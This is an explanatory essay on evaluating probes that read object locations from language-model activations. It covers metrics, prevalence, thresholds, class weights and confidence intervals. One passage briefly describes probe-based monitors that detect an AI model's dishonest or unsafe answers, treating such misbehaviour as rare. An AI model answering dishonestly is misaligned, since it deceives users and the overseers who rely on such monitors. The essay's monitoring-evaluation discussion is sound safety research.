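*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) tested decoders on simpler stories from bAbI, a generated dataset in which people carry objects between rooms. A linear probe that read an object's location from the vector at the end of a single sentence was right 42% of the time. A second decoder read where each person was and what they held, linked these readings from sentence to sentence, and applied the rule that a carried object is wherever its carrier is. It was right 98% of the time, or 97% when it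 could use only the sentences up to that point.

Liu's result shows that the activations, taken together, can hold nearly all the information needed to reconstruct the locations even when the score at one token is low. It does not show that the language model had worked out the locations, because the second decoder does much of the tracking itself and was trained with labels for people and carriers that the linear probe never had. The result fits the account of Tang and colleagues, in which the model stores information from each phrase separately and combines the relevant pieces at the end.

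### Evidence that does not depend on probe scores

Researchers can also change the activations and see what happens to the answer, which avoids the choice between accuracy, recall and precision. Oh and Demberg (2026) did this with four Gemma and Llama models in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In their texts, three boxes hold one object each, a sentence swaps the contents of two boxes, and the model has to say what one of them contains. They copied activations from a run on a different text into the original run, either at the full stop after the swap or at the colon where the answer begins.

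Copying the activations at the full stop affected the answers about only one box, the one whose contents the original question asked about. If the model had updated its whole record at the swap, the copying should have changed the answers about all three boxes. Copying at the colon had a stronger effect, and it worked for all three. Oh and Demberg conclude that some information about the swap exists before the question, but that the model resolves which object is in which box mainly when it retrieves the answer. The evidence from the box experiment also fits "mainly" better than "only". Oh and Demberg's texts contain no PUT or REMOVE phrases, and most have a single swap, so they do not test long chains of changes.

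Even if the model waits for the query, it could then work through the relevant operations one at a time across layers. Tang and colleagues tested for this with probes at the final "the" that predict what the queried box held before its last operation, before its second-to-last, and so on. Step-by-step processing should make older states readable in earlier layers than the final state, but they found no consistent pattern of this kind. They describe these probes' accuracy only as non-trivial, but a high constant baseline is less of a problem here because the argument depends on the layer where each curve peaks, not on the height of the peak.

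Transformers can learn to track changes when their training requires it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied models trained or fine-tuned to compute the order of a set of objects after a sequence of swaps, and found that these models combine the swaps across their layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that a model has less need to combine operations in the box texts, because every operation names the objects it affects and the model can pick the answer from names already in the text.

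## Over which objects should recall and precision be counted?

Tang and colleagues describe the recall and precision of their probes as "aggregated across all objects". This could mean all 100 possible objects or only the objects that the text mentions, as with non-trivial accuracy.

The choice of set does not affect recall. An object must be mentioned to be placed in a box, so both sets include every present object and therefore the same hits and misses. Precision can differ, because a false alarm about the hat counts only if the hat is in the scored set.

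The choice of objects also changes how good a given precision is. A probe that outputs "present" at random has an expected precision equal to the prevalence. Suppose a text mentions ten objects and a box holds 1.3 of them on average, which roughly matches the box texts, where about nine objects start out in seven boxes. The random probe's expected precision is then 1.3% over all 100 objects and 13% over the ten mentioned ones.

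The incremental probes on CodeLlama-13B have a precision of 13%, which is ten times better than guessing among all 100 objects but no better than guessing among only the mentioned ones.

A rule that answers "present" for every object named in the text, and ignores the boxes, has a precision of 13%, whether counted over the named objects or over all 100. A probe can therefore beat random guessing over all 100 objects by a factor of ten just by detecting which names occurred.

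### What the published figures imply

The published scores contain a clue about which objects each one covers, because accuracy, recall and precision are not independent of one another. Among N scored decisions, N × prevalence × recall are hits and N × prevalence × (1 − recall) are misses. The false alarms are again hits × (1 − precision) / precision. Misses and false alarms together make up all the errors, and their share of the decisions is 1 − accuracy. Adding them and dividing by N gives

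1 − accuracy = prevalence × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

When all the figures come from the same set of decisions, the three published scores determine the prevalence. For the local probes at the final "the", the prevalence is 0.11 / (0.37 + 0.63 × 0.43 / 0.57), or 13%. The last column of the table shows how much rounding in the published percentages could change each result.

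| Probe | Implied prevalence | Range allowed by rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental, CodeLlama-13B | 4.5% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Incremental, Llama-3.1-70B | 4.4% | 4.1–4.8% |
| Local at the query's box number, CodeLlama-13B | 5.4% | 4.9–5.8% |
| Local at the final "the", CodeLlama-13B | 13.0% | 12.3–13.8% |

The last two rows should imply the same prevalence. Both sets of probes predict what the queried box holds, so their labels are the same for any given text, and Tang and colleagues presumably tested them on the same texts. But one row implies more than twice the prevalence of the other, and rounding cannot explain the difference. In at least one row, accuracy, recall and precision must have been computed over different sets of decisions.

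The rows cannot all cover the full 100 objects. A box never holds more than three objects, so the prevalence over 100 objects is at most 3%, and the prevalence in every row is higher. The rows probably don't all cover only the mentioned objects either. They don't match each other, and the probes at the query's box number have a precision of 9%, which would be worse than guessing if about 13% of the scored labels were "present".

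The figures are consistent if accuracy is counted over the mentioned objects and precision over all 100. False alarms about unmentioned objects then lower the precision but not the accuracy, so the formula gives a prevalence that is too low, and the error grows with the number of these false alarms. In that case, the implied values are lower limits for the prevalence among mentioned objects. The highest, 13%, is close to the 14% or 15% that follows from the number of boxes.

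This is an inference from rounded figures. The last two rows could also disagree because the test texts differed, or because the precision is an average over separate probes, and the formula doesn't always hold for averages. Tang and colleagues link to their code, so reading the function that computes the scores would settle the question.

### Two kinds of false alarm

If the inference is right, we can estimate how many false alarms are for mentioned objects and how many are for unmentioned ones. For example, the local probes at the query's box number have an accuracy of 77%, and we again assume ten mentioned objects, of which 1.3 are present.

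An accuracy of 77% over ten mentioned objects means 2.3 errors per text. With a recall of 36%, the probes find 0.47 of the 1.3 present objects and miss 0.83, so the other 1.5 errors must be false alarms about mentioned objects. A precision of 9% means 0.47 × 0.91 / 0.09 ≈ 4.7 false alarms in total, so about 3.3 of them are for objects that the text never names.

The same steps give the other rows. The last column is the precision that the probes would have if only mentioned objects counted.

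| Probe | Hits | Misses | False alarms, mentioned | False alarms, unmentioned | Precision over mentioned objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental, CodeLlama-13B | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 58% |
| Incremental, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 43% |
| Local at the query's box number, CodeLlama-13B | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 24% |
| Local at the final "the", CodeLlama-13B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 57% |

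A false alarm about a mentioned object is directly relevant to entity tracking. If the query is about Box 1 and the clock probe outputs "present", the probe may have detected that the text names a clock but not that the clock is in Box 2. When the query is about Box 2, a false alarm about the jar could mean that the activations still encode the box's contents from before the jar was removed. That would not explain a false alarm about the pin, which was never in Box 2.

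A false alarm about the hat is weak evidence about tracking, since the text contains no hat. The hat probe may be responding to a related word, such as the name of another piece of clothing, or to noise. Anyone who has the text can discard these errors by checking whether the object's name occurs in it. For the probes at the query's box number, this check would raise precision from 9% to about 24% and leave recall unchanged.

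The split also shows that those probes are fairly good at detecting whether an object was mentioned but only weakly detect whether it is in the box. They output "present" for 36% of the objects in the box, 17% of the mentioned objects that are not in it (1.5 out of 8.7), and about 4% of the unmentioned objects (3.3 out of 90). At the final "the", the corresponding shares are 63%, 7% and roughly zero. The contrast between the two query tokens therefore remains when the scored set changes.

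The contrast with the incremental probes on CodeLlama-13B is less certain. In this illustration, when only mentioned objects are counted, the probes at the final "the" still have higher recall than the incremental probes but no longer have higher precision. But the 58% estimate depends on the prevalence of the incremental probes' labels, which is unknown. These probes have their own labels because they concern the boxes named in the operations. With 1.0 present objects out of ten, the estimate falls to 37%, and with 1.5 it rises to 76%.

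### Pooling decisions or averaging over objects

"Aggregated" is ambiguous too, because a researcher can combine the results of the 100 probes in two main ways. Micro-averaging adds up the hits, misses and false alarms of every probe and then computes recall and precision once. Macro-averaging computes recall and precision for each object separately and then takes the mean across objects.

The same choice arises wherever a text can have many labels. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018) assigns medical codes to hospital discharge summaries, and its micro-averages count each pair of a text and a code as a separate prediction. For entity probes, each pair would be a text and an object.

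The following example shows how much the averages can differ. Suppose a researcher tests an apple probe and a hat probe on the same 1,000 texts. The apple is present in 90 of them and the hat in 10.

| | Present | Hits | False alarms | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple probe | 90 | 81 | 27 | 90% | 75% | 96.4% |
| Hat probe | 10 | 2 | 18 | 20% | 10% | 97.4% |
| Micro-average | 100 | 83 | 45 | 83% | 65% | 96.9% |
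| Macro-average | | | | 55% | 43% | 96.9% |

The micro-average mostly describes the apple probe, because nine out of ten present cases are apples. The macro-average gives the hat probe equal weight, which lowers recall from 83% to 55%.

Accuracy is the same under both averaging methods, as *Comparing published multi-label classifier performance measures* (2015) points out, and it is higher for the hat probe than for the apple probe. The methods agree only because both probes are scored on the same number of texts. For non-trivial accuracy, the number of scored texts differs between probes. If the apple's name occurs in 500 texts and the hat's in 50, the apple probe contributes ten times as many scored decisions, so the averaging method affects non-trivial accuracy too.

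The right average depends on the question. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to testing classifiers, explains that when data come in groups, such as several measurements per patient, pooled scores describe a randomly chosen observation and averages over groups describe a randomly chosen group. For probes, pooled recall estimates how often they detect a present object drawn at random from all the texts. Macro-averaged recall, the average over objects, estimates how often they detect an object drawn at random from the list, in a randomly chosen text where it is present. Pooled recall is therefore the figure to use for judging how much of a typical box the probes recover, and macro-averaged recall for judging whether the method works for most objects.

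A third option is to compute the score for each text and average over texts. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) calls this per-instance averaging. If the probes find all three objects in one text's queried box and miss the only object in another's, pooled recall is 75%, but the average over the two texts is 50%.

In the box experiment, pooled and macro-averaged recall should be similar, since the program that generated the texts chose the objects at random. With about 5,000 test prompts and 1.3 present objects in each, every object would be present in about 65 prompts. Pooled and macro-averaged precision could still differ if a few probes produced most of the false alarms. The choice between pooling and macro-averaging matters much more in ordinary text, because a few people and places appear far more often than the rest.

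*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) gives a real example of such a gap. One version of its method, tested on Reuters news stories, always predicted the common label "earn" and had an F1 of 41.6% when micro-averaged but 10.9% when macro-averaged. A second version considered each label separately and stopped overusing "earn", which raised the macro-average to 38.2%. The micro-average hardly changed, so reporting it alone would have hidden the improvement.

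Macro-averaging also has a weakness. Lipton and colleagues show that it can hide a classifier that applies a rare label to everything. Suppose 99 probes together have 800 hits, 200 misses and 200 false alarms, so their pooled F1 is 0.80. The hundredth object is present in one text out of 1,000. If its probe never outputs "present", pooled F1 stays at 0.80. If the probe always outputs "present", it adds one hit and 999 false alarms, and pooled F1 falls to 0.53. But the probe's own F1 rises from zero to 0.002, so the macro-average rises very slightly.

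A macro-average can also be taken over the two labels of a single probe, "present" and "not present". Henning and colleagues recommend macro-averages for imbalanced data because they treat all classes equally. The hat probe has an F1 of 0.13 for "present" and 0.99 for "not present", which average to 0.56. This is misleadingly high, since the probe misses eight hats out of ten. Pooling over both labels doesn't help either, because micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 then all equal accuracy, as Opitz proves. Tang and colleagues avoid both problems by scoring only the "present" label.

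### Objects that are rarely or never present

If an object is never present in the test set, its recall is undefined (zero divided by zero). Its precision is zero if the probe ever reports the object and undefined if it never does. Pooling the counts across objects avoids this problem, because such an object adds no hits or misses, and its false alarms still lower the pooled precision. A macro-average needs a rule for handling these undefined scores.

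Suppose 20 of the 100 objects are never present, and the probes for the other 80 have an average recall of 60%. The macro-averaged recall of the same probes is 60% if we leave out the 20 objects, 48% if we count recall for each of them as zero, and 68% if we count it as 100%. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends reporting recall for such objects as undefined unless the researchers fixed a convention for the average in advance.

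Some scoring programs record precision as zero when a probe never outputs "present", although its precision is then undefined. This convention can affect average precision even when every object is present somewhere. If many of the probes at the query's box number never output "present", macro-averaged precision could fall to 9% even if only mentioned objects are scored. This is one reason the inference about the scored set needs checking against the code.

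Leaving out undefined values can distort precision in the other direction. If a probe misses every apple and raises no false alarms, its precision is undefined and is left out of the average, but its recall of zero still counts. Average precision then covers only the probes that predicted "present" at least once, even though average recall covers all of them.

Objects that are present only once or twice cause a milder version of the same problem. If an object is present in one case, its recall must be either 0% or 100%. Whether the probe detects that case changes macro-averaged recall over 100 objects by one percentage point, but changes pooled recall over 6,500 present cases by less than 0.02 points.

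## How do base rate, threshold and class weights move precision and recall?

Precision can change a great deal while the activations and the probe stay exactly the same. It depends on the prevalence π, the recall r and the false-alarm rate f, which is the share of absent objects that the probe calls "present":

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The numerator is the share of all decisions that are hits, and the second term of the denominator is the share that are false alarms. Recall is calculated only from cases where the object is present, and the false-alarm rate only from cases where it is absent, so making one group larger does not by itself change either rate. Precision uses both groups, so it depends on their sizes.

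The next table varies only the prevalence. It holds recall at 63% and the false-alarm rate at 7%, roughly the values estimated above for the local probes at the final "the" over mentioned objects.

| Prevalence | Hits per 10,000 decisions | False alarms per 10,000 decisions | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,150 | 350 | 90% | 0.74 |
| 13% | 819 | 609 | 57% | 0.60 |
| 1.3% | 82 | 691 | 11% | 0.18 |

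Dividing hits by false alarms makes the pattern easier to see:

hits / false alarms = π/(1 − π) × r/f

These probes are nine times as likely to output "present" for a present object as for an absent one. With balanced labels, that gives nine hits per false alarm, but at a prevalence of 1.3%, absent objects outnumber present ones by 76 to one. At that prevalence, a probe with 63% recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% for half of its "present" outputs to be correct.

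The last row holds only if the extra absent objects are as hard to reject as the first ones. That would be realistic for a long text that named 100 objects spread over about 75 boxes. When a researcher instead scores all 100 possible objects in the seven-box texts, most of the added objects are never named. The probes at the final "the" hardly ever report unnamed objects, so their overall false-alarm rate drops to about 0.6% and their precision stays near 57%.

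*Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) describes how prevalence affects programs that identify the language of a web page. In its example, a program finds 99% of the pages in a rare language and wrongly accepts only 0.01% of all others. If 10,000 of 100 billion pages are in that language, the program collects 9,900 correct pages and about ten million wrong ones, so its precision is just under 0.1%.

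Their model for 224 languages had a median F1 of 96.8% on test data, but for most languages the text it collected in a real crawl was too noisy to use. Rarity was only one of several causes. Half of the supposed Oromo text was English sentences that contained "essay" at least three times, a word that shares common letter sequences with Oromo.

Caswell and colleagues recommend reporting the false-alarm rate alongside precision and recall, so that readers can calculate precision for the prevalence they choose. They add that the false-alarm rate still depends on the mix of negatives, and that only a rate for a single kind of negative is fully independent of that mix. This is a reason to report separate false-alarm rates for mentioned and unmentioned objects when evaluating entity probes.

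### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold on a probe's score can only add "present" answers. The number of present objects is fixed, so recall rises or stays the same. Precision usually falls because the added answers have lower scores and are more often wrong, but it can also rise. For example, if the highest score belongs to an absent object and the next three belong to present ones, precision is zero when only the highest score is above the threshold and 75% when all four are.

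To see how much the threshold matters, suppose a probe's scores for absent objects follow a bell curve, and its scores for present objects follow a bell curve of the same width, centred 1.8 standard deviations higher. At a prevalence of 13%, the same probe could give any of these results, depending on the threshold. Thresholds are in standard deviations above the mean score for absent objects.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
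|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 90% | 30% | 72% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 79% | 43% | 83% |
| 1.48 | 7% | 63% | 57% | 89% |
| 2.0 | 2% | 42% | 74% | 91% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 24% | 85% | 90% |

The middle row matches the published scores of the local probes at the final "the". The other rows are invented, because Tang and colleagues report only one pair of recall and precision for each set of probes, a single point on a curve like this one. A reader might conclude from the first row alone that the probe finds nearly every entity but is usually wrong, and from the last row alone that it misses most entities but is usually right.

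Single points can still settle some comparisons. At the final "the", the local probes have more hits and fewer false alarms than the local probes at the query's box number. Raising the threshold of the weaker set would remove false alarms but also hits, of which it already has too few. Lowering it would add hits but also false alarms, of which it already has too many. So no common shift of the threshold could bring the weaker set level with the stronger one. (Shifting each of the 100 thresholds separately might help more, if some probes are too strict and others too lax.)

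The comparison with the incremental probes is rougher because their labels are different, but the same reasoning applies. They could reach a recall of 63% only by raising even more false alarms than they do now. We can't tell from the published figures whether a stricter threshold would give these probes good precision at a low recall. If it did, the box numbers in the operation phrases would hold at least some usable information about the contents of a box.

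### What class weights do to the threshold

The low precision of the incremental probes may partly come from how they were trained. Most probes learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe assigns a lower probability to the correct label. Tang and colleagues used class weights, which multiply this penalty by the inverse of the correct label's frequency.

The effect on an ideal probe can be derived in a few steps. Let q be the true probability that the object is present, given the activations, and let p be the probability that the probe outputs. With a weight w₁ for "present" and w₀ for "not present", the expected penalty is

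−q w₁ log p − (1 − q) w₀ log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives the output with the smallest penalty:

p/(1 − p) = (w₁/w₀) × q/(1 − q)

Inverse-frequency weights are w₁ = 1/π and w₀ = 1/(1 − π), where π is the prevalence in the training data, so w₁/w₀ = (1 − π)/π. A score of zero corresponds to p = 1/2, and p exceeds 1/2 exactly when q/(1 − q) exceeds π/(1 − π), that is, when q > π. An ideal probe with these weights therefore outputs "present" whenever the object is more likely than average to be present. *Multiclass Classification via Class-Weighted Nearest Neighbors* (2020) makes the general point that, with two classes, choosing weights amounts to choosing a threshold.

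In the box experiment, the training labels cover all 100 objects, so π is about 1.3%, not 13%. A miss then counts 76 times as much as a false alarm. If the activations indicated a 2% chance that the apple was in Box 1, an ideal weighted probe would output "present", even though such predictions would be wrong 49 times out of 50.

Moving the threshold can undo the class weights after training. Taking logarithms in the last formula shows that the weights add a constant, ln((1 − π)/π), to the score. At a prevalence of 1.3% the constant is 4.3, so raising the threshold from zero to 4.3 restores the usual rule of answering "present" when the object is more likely present than absent.

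A medical study found a shift of the predicted size. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) trained logistic regressions, the same kind of model as a linear probe, on simulated patients. It compared training on the original data with training on data balanced by dropping common cases, copying rare ones or creating artificial ones. It did not test weights, but copying a rare case 76 times has much the same effect on the penalty as weighting it by 76. When 1% of patients had the disease, the balanced models' scores were typically too high by 4.5 or more, and the formula predicts ln(99), or about 4.6. Correcting the constant brought the typical error close to zero.

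Balancing did not make the models better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. The same study includes real data on 3,369 women with tumours in or near an ovary, 20% of them malignant. Without balancing, and with a threshold of 0.5 on the predicted probability, the models detected about 30% of the malignant tumours and correctly rejected 96% of the benign ones. Balancing the data raised detection to around 70% and lowered correct rejections to around 76%. Lowering the threshold to the prevalence, 0.192, without balancing had about the same effect. By the formula for precision, either change lowers precision from about two thirds to between 41% and 47%.

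### Real probes are not ideal probes

Changing the class weights is equivalent to moving the threshold for a probe that outputs the best possible probability for every input. A probe with many parameters and few training examples may instead fit its training data perfectly. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) trained classifiers on data that a straight boundary could separate without error. With enough training, the boundary settled as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides, whatever the class weights were. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) gives a theory for linear classifiers, in which class weights determine the final solution only for the part of the data that no straight boundary can separate.

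This can easily happen with entity probes. CodeLlama-13B's vectors contain 5,120 numbers each, and Tang and colleagues trained on about 5,000 prompts. A linear probe with more adjustable weights than examples can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. But they trained for 64 passes through the data in batches of 1,024, or only about 320 updates, so the boundary may have been far from its final position. It is hard to predict how much influence the class weights kept.

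The published scores suggest that the probes at the final "the" do not behave like ideal weighted probes. About 13% of mentioned objects are in the queried box, ten times the 1.3% cutoff. If the vector encodes which objects the text has named, as the mention probes suggest, an ideal weighted probe would classify a named object as "present" unless the vector also contained strong evidence that the object was elsewhere. Fewer than 1.3% of the named objects it classified as absent would be in the box.

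The earlier estimate, for texts that name ten objects, gives a very different figure. The actual probes reject about 8.6 of the ten objects, and 0.48 of those, or nearly 6%, are in the box. The probes are stricter on new texts than the class weights suggest. Overfitting is a likely reason. Each object is present in only about 65 of the 5,000 training prompts, so a probe may fit the details of those prompts and fail to recognise the object in a new one.

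The class weights plausibly explain part of the incremental probes' low precision, but the training recipe isn't enough to determine how large their effect is. Resetting the threshold on held-out data would help measure it. Tang and colleagues reserve 10% of the texts in their dataset for development and use 45% each for training and testing. A researcher could choose the threshold on the development texts, for instance the lowest one that gives a precision of at least 50%, and then apply it once to the test texts.

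If recall at that threshold was still substantial, the published 13% would mostly reflect the threshold. If precision stayed low at every threshold, the probes could not separate present objects from absent ones, and different class weights would not have changed that conclusion. Overfitting could still explain this result, so it would not prove that the information is missing from the activations.

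### Training on lopsided data

Besides shifting the threshold, class weights could also change what a probe learns. Testing this requires a metric that does not depend on the threshold. A common choice is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Another is the recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.

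In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) used both scores for probes that detect unsafe replies. In one of their two datasets, between 2% and 12% of the replies were unsafe, depending on the model. Class weights did not help the linear probes overall, and tended to hurt when a probe trained on one language model was applied to another. Weights did help attention probes, which have to learn which tokens to read as well as how to combine the activations. Bakker and Louizos suggest that training does little to teach such a probe to find the informative tokens when the examples that contain them are rare. The probes in the box experiment read a single fixed token, so they do not have this problem.

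Class weights can help larger models more. In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Dong and Zhong (2026) used six penalties to train three biological models to identify cell types. On data from patients with multiple sclerosis, inverse-frequency weights raised the average recall for rare cell types from 60% to 69%. The number of training examples for a cell type predicted the gain better than its share of the dataset. The types with the fewest examples gained most, except for a few that no penalty helped. These results may not carry over to probes, which leave the activations unchanged, because Dong and Zhong retrained some or all of each model.

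A researcher with very few positive examples must also choose whether to keep all the negatives or discard most of them to balance the data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) compared the two options in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They were interested in monitoring AI systems that rarely misbehave, where researchers would have thousands of harmless examples and a handful of harmful ones.

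The two tasks were detecting spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B and detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The unbalanced training sets had 1,750 negative examples for spam and 340 for dishonesty, while the balanced sets had only as many negatives as positives. The next table gives the average change from keeping all the negatives, for the five best kinds of probe, with recall measured at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

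| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

Extra negatives helped most when positives were scarcest, which is unsurprising, since a balanced set with five positives has only ten examples. The last two rows are for probes that Tyagi and Heimersheim trained on emails and tested on text messages. For these probes, the advantage mostly disappeared or reversed, perhaps because the extra negatives made them learn more about what ordinary emails look like.

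The linear probes in this study used balanced class weights even when the classes were imbalanced, so the results support keeping the negatives but are not evidence against weighting. The probes in the box experiment had about 65 positives per object, which is in the range where keeping the negatives made little difference to the AUC.

Tyagi and Heimersheim's test sets contain equal numbers of positives and negatives, so precision measured on them would greatly overstate a probe's precision on the rare misbehaviour they have in mind. A probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate has 99% precision on balanced data, but only 8% if one case in 1,000 is positive. The balance does not distort the AUC or the recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.

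In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) varied the imbalance on a larger scale to test whether sparse autoencoders help when one class is rare. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a vector as a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. The researchers trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and set the share of positives in both training and test data at 19 levels from 5% to 95%. Adding probes on sparse autoencoder features to a set of ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw activations, did not improve average performance at any level of imbalance.

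That result suggests that ordinary linear probes handle moderate imbalance about as well as the more elaborate alternative. But Kantamneni and colleagues score everything by AUC, which does not show how many of a probe's reports would be wrong at a given prevalence. Their lowest share of positives, 5%, is about four times the share in the box experiment when all 100 objects count.

### How few positives widen the uncertainty

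Rare labels also make recall harder to measure, because only the present cases count towards it. Suppose a probe detects 12 of 20 present objects. Its measured recall is 60%, but another 20 cases could easily have given 45% or 75%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this. For a measured share s out of n cases, it is

(s + z²/2n ± z √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

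| Present cases | Detected | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | 58% to 62% |

The number of absent cases doesn't affect how precisely a test set measures recall. A test set with 20 present objects and 100,000 absent ones gives a very precise estimate of accuracy, but recall could still be anywhere between 40% and 75%.

Many papers use a simpler formula, s ± 1.96 √(s(1 − s)/n), which fails for small samples. If a probe detects all 20 objects, this interval has zero width, as though recall were certain to be 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such formulas on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 cases, the simple 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

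These formulas assume that the cases are independent, but decisions about the same text can share errors. The 100 local probes read the same vector, so if it represents the query poorly, the peach, watch and apple probes may all miss at once. Errors can also be linked across queries. If the model associates the watch with Box 2 instead of Box 1, the watch probe is likely to miss when the query names Box 1 and to raise a false alarm when it names Box 2. Tang and colleagues describe their subsets as around 700 items, or around 5,000 sentences, which fits 700 texts with a query for each of the seven boxes.

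*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much such grouping can affect the standard error in tests of language models. The correction adds a term to the squared standard error, and this term grows when cases from the same group tend to be right or wrong together. The corrected standard error was three times the naive one for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger for RACE-H, which has fewer questions per passage.

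A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of cultural values in language models, gives a quick estimate. If each group contains m cases on average and the correlation between cases in a group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + ρ(m − 1)

With 1.3 present objects per prompt, 5,000 test prompts contain about 6,500 present cases, or roughly nine per text. If the cases were independent, a recall of 63% would be accurate to within 1.2 percentage points. A correlation of 0.1 between cases in the same text widens this margin to 1.6 points. Even if the probe always detected or missed all the cases in a text together, the margin would be 3.6 points, which is far too small to explain the gap in recall between the two query tokens.

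The recall of a single object's probe is much less certain, because it is measured on fewer cases. The apple has only about 65 present cases. They are close to independent, since the apple is in at most one box per text and each case therefore comes from a different text. With 65 cases, a measured recall of 63% would have an interval from 51% to 74%. A ranking of the 100 objects by recall would therefore mostly reflect chance, unless the true differences were large.

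A confidence interval for precision needs more care, because precision's denominator, the number of "present" answers, changes from sample to sample. One practical method is the bootstrap. The researcher randomly draws as many texts as the test set contains, with replacement, recomputes precision, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The software library *evalci* (2026) draws whole groups, which keeps all decisions about a text together. The bootstrap also fails with few texts, and *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for corrections of this kind.

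These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from which examples ended up in the test set. The choice of training examples also matters, since a probe trained on five positive examples might have been quite different with another five. This is why Tyagi and Heimersheim trained most of their probes ten times on differently shuffled data. The equivalent for the box experiment would be to retrain the probes on several random subsets of the training texts and report how much recall and precision vary.

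## Would a different metric do better?

Recall and precision must be read together, and each pair of values applies to only one threshold. Many researchers want a single number, to rank probes or to plot a curve over the layers. Balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient come from the same confusion matrix as recall and precision. ROC area and average precision use the probe's raw scores and need no threshold.

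We can compare the metrics based on counts using an invented example of 1,000 decisions about mentioned objects, with a prevalence of 13% and error rates similar to those estimated for the local probes at the final "the".

| | Output "present" | Output "not present" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the box | 82 hits | 48 misses | 130 |
| Object not in the box | 61 false alarms | 809 correct rejections | 870 |

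Accuracy is 89.1%, and always answering "not present" would score 87%.

### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy gives the two labels equal weight, however common each one is:

balanced accuracy = (recall + rejection rate) / 2

In the example this is (63.1% + 93.0%) / 2, or 78%. The rejection rate is simply the recall for the label "not present", so many papers call the same score macro-averaged recall. (The average runs over the two labels here, not over the 100 objects.)

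A constant answer has a recall of 100% on one label and zero on the others, so its macro-averaged recall is 50% with two labels and 1/C with C labels, at any prevalence. Guillou, Stymne and colleagues (2019), in *Findings of the 2016 WMT Shared Task on Cross-lingual Pronoun Prediction*, give this as the reason for making that metric the official score of a contest in which programs filled in missing pronouns in translations. A macro-averaged recall of 70% is then clearly good, whereas an accuracy of 70% means little without the baseline for that test set.

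Tang and colleagues use chance levels of 0.5 for local probes and about 0.12 for global ones. These are the values of 1/C, and they would have been the right baselines for balanced accuracy.

The ranking in the pronoun contest depended on the metric. Among the English–German entries, the one with the highest accuracy (74.7%) came fourth in macro-averaged recall, with 50.4%. One of its two components was a neural network that failed completely on the rare pronouns. The winning team also entered a second version of its program, trained without extra weight on rare pronouns. That version had higher accuracy than the winner (72.9% against 71.5%) but lower macro-averaged recall (58.4% against 64.4%).

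Balanced accuracy also suits the way Tang and colleagues trained their probes. Their class weights give an ideal probe the threshold derived in the previous section, and that threshold maximizes balanced accuracy.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the metric in its title for choosing language models to grade other models' answers. It argues that such a grader often has to estimate how common some behaviour is, and that errors on either label distort the estimate.

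As *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) points out, balanced accuracy does not change with prevalence as long as the recall on each label stays the same. This makes it easy to compare across datasets, but it also hides how many of a probe's "present" answers are false alarms. A probe with 90% recall and a 90% rejection rate has a balanced accuracy of 90% at any prevalence, yet at a prevalence of 1.3% about nine in ten of its "present" answers are wrong. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers software for detecting early oesophageal cancer, warns that balanced accuracy can overstate clinical usefulness for this reason.

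### F1 and the rule that always answers "present"

F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, is 0.60 in the example. Always answering "not present" produces no hits and so an F1 of zero, which can give the impression that F1 needs no baseline. But a rule that always answers "present" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence π, so its score is

F1 = 2 × π × 1 / (π + 1) = 2π / (1 + π)

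At a prevalence of 13% this is 0.26 / 1.13, or 0.23. With balanced labels it is 0.67.

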